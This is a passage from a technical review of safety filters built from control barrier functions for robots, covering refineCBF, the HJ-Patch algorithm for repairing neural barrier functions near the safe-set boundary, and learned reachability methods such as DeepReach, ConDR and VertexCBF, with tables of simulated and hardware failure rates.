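The comparison is narrow. The non-adaptive baseline also runs refineCBF, but it receives no information about the change, so it does not account for the obstacle. The trials show that the updates arrive soon enough to be useful, but not that refineCBF adapts better than other methods would.

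The filter issues commands 50 times a second, while a desktop computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card updates the value function two to five times a second, extending the horizon by 0.1 seconds each time. After the quadcopter detected the hidden obstacle, the function converged again in under two seconds, and so in at most ten updates. Tonkens and colleagues explain this speed by noting that many realistic changes affect only part of the state space, so most of the old function remains useful.

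They also compared refineCBF with a backup CBF in simulation. A quadcopter with a forward-facing camera had to stay within the space it could see, and its goal lay behind an obstacle. The backup manoeuvre, stopping and hovering, kept the quadcopter safe but left it stuck in front of the obstacle. The refined function took speed into account, so as the quadcopter approached quickly, the filter pushed it upwards. It then saw more free space, the safe set expanded, and it flew over the obstacle. A different backup manoeuvre might have avoided the deadlock, but someone would have had to design it for this situation.

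In the hardware trials, a motion-capture system measured each robot's position, and Tonkens and colleagues simulated the sensors that detected the obstacles and the wind, so the trials did not test perception. The method also needs an accurate model of the robot with known bounds on the disturbance. None of the models refined during operation had more than four state variables, and every iteration updated the whole grid, even where the function was already correct. Updating the whole grid is wasteful when a candidate function has only small errors, so the group also developed HJ-Patch, which updates only states near the boundary of the safe set.

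## Patching a neural barrier function near its boundary

Engineers often train a neural network as a barrier function when they have no formula for one. Training penalises violations of the barrier condition at sampled states, so a low training error shows only that the condition holds at most of those samples. A few remaining violations near the boundary of the safe set can cause many failures, because a filter that intervenes as little as possible lets the robot travel along that boundary.

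Suppose a network reproduces the correct function for the wall, z − v²/2, except at speeds between 2.9 and 3.1 m/s, where it overestimates the margin by 0.5 m at 3 m/s and by less on either side. If the training data cover speeds up to 10 m/s, only 2% of the samples fall in this range, but a vehicle that slows from 5 m/s along the edge of the safe set must pass through it. Between 3.1 and 3 m/s, the overestimate grows as the vehicle slows, so the filter requires only about 0.4 m/s² of braking instead of 1. If the nominal controller is coasting, the vehicle reaches 3 m/s with 4 m left, which is the doomed state (4, 3).

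In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) defined an almost-barrier function as one that meets the barrier condition everywhere on its boundary except on a "leaking" part, which makes up at most a fraction ε of the boundary's area. They trained such functions for neural network controllers that steer a car along a path. To check the boundary between samples, they used methods that bound a network's output over a whole region. They certified 99% of the boundary for a simple car model, 86% for a model with tyre slip and 91% in the racing simulator TORCS. These figures are shares of area and are a poor guide to the chance of a crash, since a car may cross the uncertified part on every lap or never. They proposed using the known leaks to warn a human driver in advance. Qin and Gao then worked with Herbert's group on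 a way to close the leaks.

### How HJ-Patch works

Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023), in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, start from a learned or otherwise doubtful function h⁰, evaluated on a grid. Their algorithm, HJ-Patch, keeps a list of active cells:

1. Put every cell near the boundary on the list, meaning every cell where |h| is at most a small threshold ζ.
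2. Remove any cells that another method, such as neural network verification, has already certified.
3. Apply the shrinking update to the cells on the list.
4. Keep only the cells whose value fell.
5. Add their neighbours, and drop any cell that is no longer near the boundary.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the list is empty.

In the wall example, assume the vehicle can also accelerate at up to 1 m/s². Boundary cells at 1 m/s or 5 m/s pass the check and leave the list after one update. Cells just below 3 m/s fail it, because every command lowers their value. Cells just above 3 m/s pass at first, because braking takes the vehicle towards states whose values the network set too high. Once those values have fallen, step 5 puts the cells above 3 m/s back on the list, and their values fall too. The updates spread this way until they have removed the whole error. HJ-Patch never updates a cell such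 as (8, 3), which is far from the boundary.

If the algorithm converges, its result is the largest control invariant subset of the initial safe set. The proof first shows that the result is control invariant. A cell leaves the list only if its value did not fall, so some command keeps h from falling there. That remains true unless a neighbouring value used to calculate the cell's slope changes, in which case step 5 returns the cell to the list. When the list is empty, every cell near the boundary has a command that keeps h from falling, so the robot can stay inside.

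HJ-Patch removes only the states it has to, those from which the robot cannot stay in the initial safe set forever. The shrinking update would remove only such states if it ran on the whole grid. HJ-Patch lowers the values of only some cells at each step, so its values are never below those of the full update, and it cannot remove a state that the full update would keep.

HJ-Patch therefore cannot repair a safe set that is too small. The cautious wall function z − v², for example, has such a set and still needs refineCBF. HJ-Patch suits a network that labels too many states safe but is otherwise good.

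The theorem also allows the patched set to contain failure states if the initial safe set does, so the 2026 version of the algorithm first lowers h to ℓ wherever h is higher. The exact algorithm never finishes if values keep falling by ever smaller amounts. In practice, the software excludes from the safe set any states whose values are barely changing, then stops.

A control invariant safe set does not guarantee a valid filter for every decay rate γ. HJ-Patch does not change the network's values deep inside the set, where h may fall faster than a small γ allows. Tonkens and colleagues therefore claim a valid filter only for a suitably chosen γ. A large enough γ works because h exceeds ζ wherever the algorithm has not checked the rate of change, but a large γ also makes the filter intervene late. They suggest widening the band around the boundary or replacing h with the distance to the edge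 of the patched set.

The proof covers only the grid points. Between them, the filter relies on interpolated values and slopes, which are accurate only if the grid is fine enough. Tonkens and colleagues propose covering the points in between by adding an artificial disturbance scaled to the grid spacing.

### Tests in simulation

The first tests used the cruise control problem, which has only two state variables and therefore allows a fine grid. Tonkens and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories that would all have failed without a filter. With the distance to the obstacle as the barrier function, 14% failed. They then distorted a correct function near part of its boundary to imitate a learning error, and 51% failed. After patching, none failed in either case. HJ-Patch needed 1.97% as many cell updates as refineCBF in the first case and 0.85% in the second.

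Even with no failures in 100 independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The runs support the theorem's prediction for a fine grid but could not prove it on their own.

Tonkens and colleagues ran the harder tests on two quadrotor models, with four and six state variables. For each model, they trained a neural barrier function together with a controller that rights the quadrotor from a random starting position. They then ran the filter with either that learned controller or a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller designed from a linear model. The table gives the percentage of trajectories that became unsafe.

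| State variables | Nominal controller | Unpatched network | HJ-Patch | refineCBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Learned | 66.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | LQR | 52.7 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 | Learned | 2.3 | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 6 | LQR | 57.3 | 0.7 | 16.2 |

In four dimensions, patching removed most of the failures, and global refinement removed slightly more. HJ-Patch cut the share of the grid labelled safe from 31.5% to 22.7%, so more than a quarter of the states the network had labelled safe were false positives or close to it. Some of the unpatched failures may have begun in states where no filter could have prevented them.

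When a patched filter did let the quadrotor leave the safe set, the quadrotor tended to stay out longer. HJ-Patch stops lowering a cell's value once it drops below −ζ. This leaves the function nearly flat outside the safe set, so there is little slope to guide the quadrotor back.

The six-variable results are less intuitive, because with the learned controller, global refinement did worse than the unpatched network. Tonkens and colleagues had to use a coarse grid to make refineCBF computationally feasible, and they suspect that this caused the remaining failures. RefineCBF recalculates the function everywhere on that grid, so it can replace good values from the network with worse ones, while HJ-Patch leaves most of the network's values unchanged. The refined function labelled fewer states safe than the patched one, 2.8% of the grid against 3.7%, yet more of its trajectories failed. This suggests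 that inaccurate slopes, and not only false labels, contributed to the failures.

The network's low failure rate of 2.3% is also a poor predictor of its performance with other controllers. With the LQR controller, the same network failed in 57.3% of runs. A filter is supposed to work with any nominal controller, and testing it with only one can miss a serious flaw.

HJ-Patch used 7.3 million cell updates in four dimensions, about a thirteenth of refineCBF's 95 million. In six dimensions it used 16 million, a hundredth of refineCBF's 1.6 billion. The reduction in running time depends on the hardware, because a graphics card can update a full grid in parallel, while a short, irregular list of cells suits an ordinary processor better. Tonkens and colleagues estimate that the method extends HJ reachability by one or two state variables. At a hundred grid points per variable, each added variable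 multiplies the number of cells by a hundred, so a hundredfold reduction in updates offsets one added variable.

### Patching while the robot drives

In their 2026 paper, Tonkens and colleagues tested whether HJ-Patch was fast enough to use during operation. A simulated Jackal robot with a short-range laser scanner discovered obstacles as it drove towards a goal. Its model had four state variables and a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s, so the robot could not stop.

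A common shortcut is to compute a barrier function for each obstacle separately and require the robot to satisfy all of them. This can fail. In the narrowing corridor, the combined function labelled an unsafe region between two obstacles as safe, and robots that used it collided. The combined function is still a good starting point for patching, because any state that is safe with both obstacles present is also safe with each one alone. The combined set therefore contains every safe state, along with some unsafe ones that patching must remove. Given enough time, HJ-Patch produced a function close to the one computed from scratch, while refineCBF produced one that was safe but more cautious.

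When the robot had to detect obstacles itself, there was little time to update the function. Recomputing it from scratch took too long, and the robot collided. RefineCBF updated it fast enough on a graphics card but not on an ordinary processor. HJ-Patch avoided collisions in 9 of 10 runs on an ordinary processor. In the failed run, two consecutive updates reached the filter late, which Tonkens and colleagues suggest may have caused the collision.

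### Learning the whole solution

HJ-Patch still needs a grid, so other researchers have tried to do without one. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network so that the HJ equation nearly holds at sampled states and times. Kim and colleagues used it to train their Reachability Barrier Networks, which are smooth by design and so have a gradient everywhere. The largest problem they tried involves three vehicles that must avoid one another, described by nine state variables, and training took about seven hours on one graphics card.

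To measure the network's errors, the researchers simulated 3 million starting states and compared each predicted margin with the simulated one. From these errors they calculated a correction δ to subtract from the learned function. A state that the corrected function labels safe is then safe with a probability they set between 98.5% and 99.5%.

They compared the result with a conventional neural CBF, trained on regions the designer marks as safe or unsafe. At γ = 0.5, 28.2% of simulated runs with the neural CBF began in a state labelled safe and ended in a collision. The same happened in 1.4% of runs with the Reachability Barrier Network and in none after the correction. However, the corrected function wrongly labelled the starting state unsafe in 12% of runs.

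The tests on three wheeled robots included another useful comparison. Kim and colleagues computed an exact grid solution for two robots and applied it to each robot and its nearest neighbour. Averaged over the three decay rates, the results per minute were:

| Filter | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability Barrier Network | 0.8 | 24.1 |
| Exact solution for pairs | 0.8 | 16.8 |
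| Neural CBF | 4.3 | 16.5 |

On this evidence, the robots got more done with the learned nine-variable function than with functions solved for pairs, but they did not collide less.

The probabilistic guarantee applies only to starting states drawn in the same way as the calibration samples, and only over a one-second horizon. A robot in use does not visit states at random, and a nominal controller may keep steering it into the small share of states where the network is wrong.

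Training the network to err on the side of caution can reduce this risk. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) penalises DeepReach mainly for overestimating safety and aims for a margin ε below the true solution. The paper proves that the exact solution of its modified equation never exceeds the true value and falls below it by at most ε times the horizon. The trained network only approximates that solution. On a six-variable pursuit problem with a known answer, the network's value was at or below the true value at 99% of states, compared with 47% for DeepReach.

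Givens and colleagues also tested a switching filter on larger problems, over a one-second horizon. Herbert co-wrote MADR, another baseline in the table, which extends DeepReach by adding training examples from simulated short-term plans. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Problem | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 15.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
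| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 8.5 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

Nobody had verified that the starting states were safe, so some of these collisions may have been unavoidable. Givens and colleagues offer a statistical bound on how far the trained network violates the equation. The bound covers 99% of states drawn the same way as their samples.

These networks cover a fixed horizon. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) instead approximates the value function for an unlimited horizon. Training only on the equation for this function can produce a useless constant solution. For an inverted pendulum, such training gave a safe set that was empty in four of five attempts and contained only unsafe states in the fifth. *VertexCBF* therefore adds training examples from a search over sequences of extreme commands, such as full torque in either direction. It was tested on 15 systems with up to 13 state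 variables. For the largest, a quadrotor, 1.1% of the states labelled safe led to failure in simulation, compared with 5.8% without the added examples. The paper gives no formal guarantee and relies on simulations to check each network.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use reinforcement learning against a simulated adversary, which requires a simulator but no equations of motion. Their filter kept a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables safe in all 50 trials, compared with 38% of trials for a switching filter and 16% for the unfiltered controller. They prove that the exact value function gives a valid filter, but the proof does not extend to the trained approximation. *V-OCBF* (2025) aims to learn a CBVF from recorded demonstrations, without a simulator or equations of motion.

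HJ-Patch could in principle repair any of these networks, but a grid for 13 variables, let alone 36, is too large to compute. Tonkens and colleagues propose combining their updates with high-dimensional learned functions in future work.
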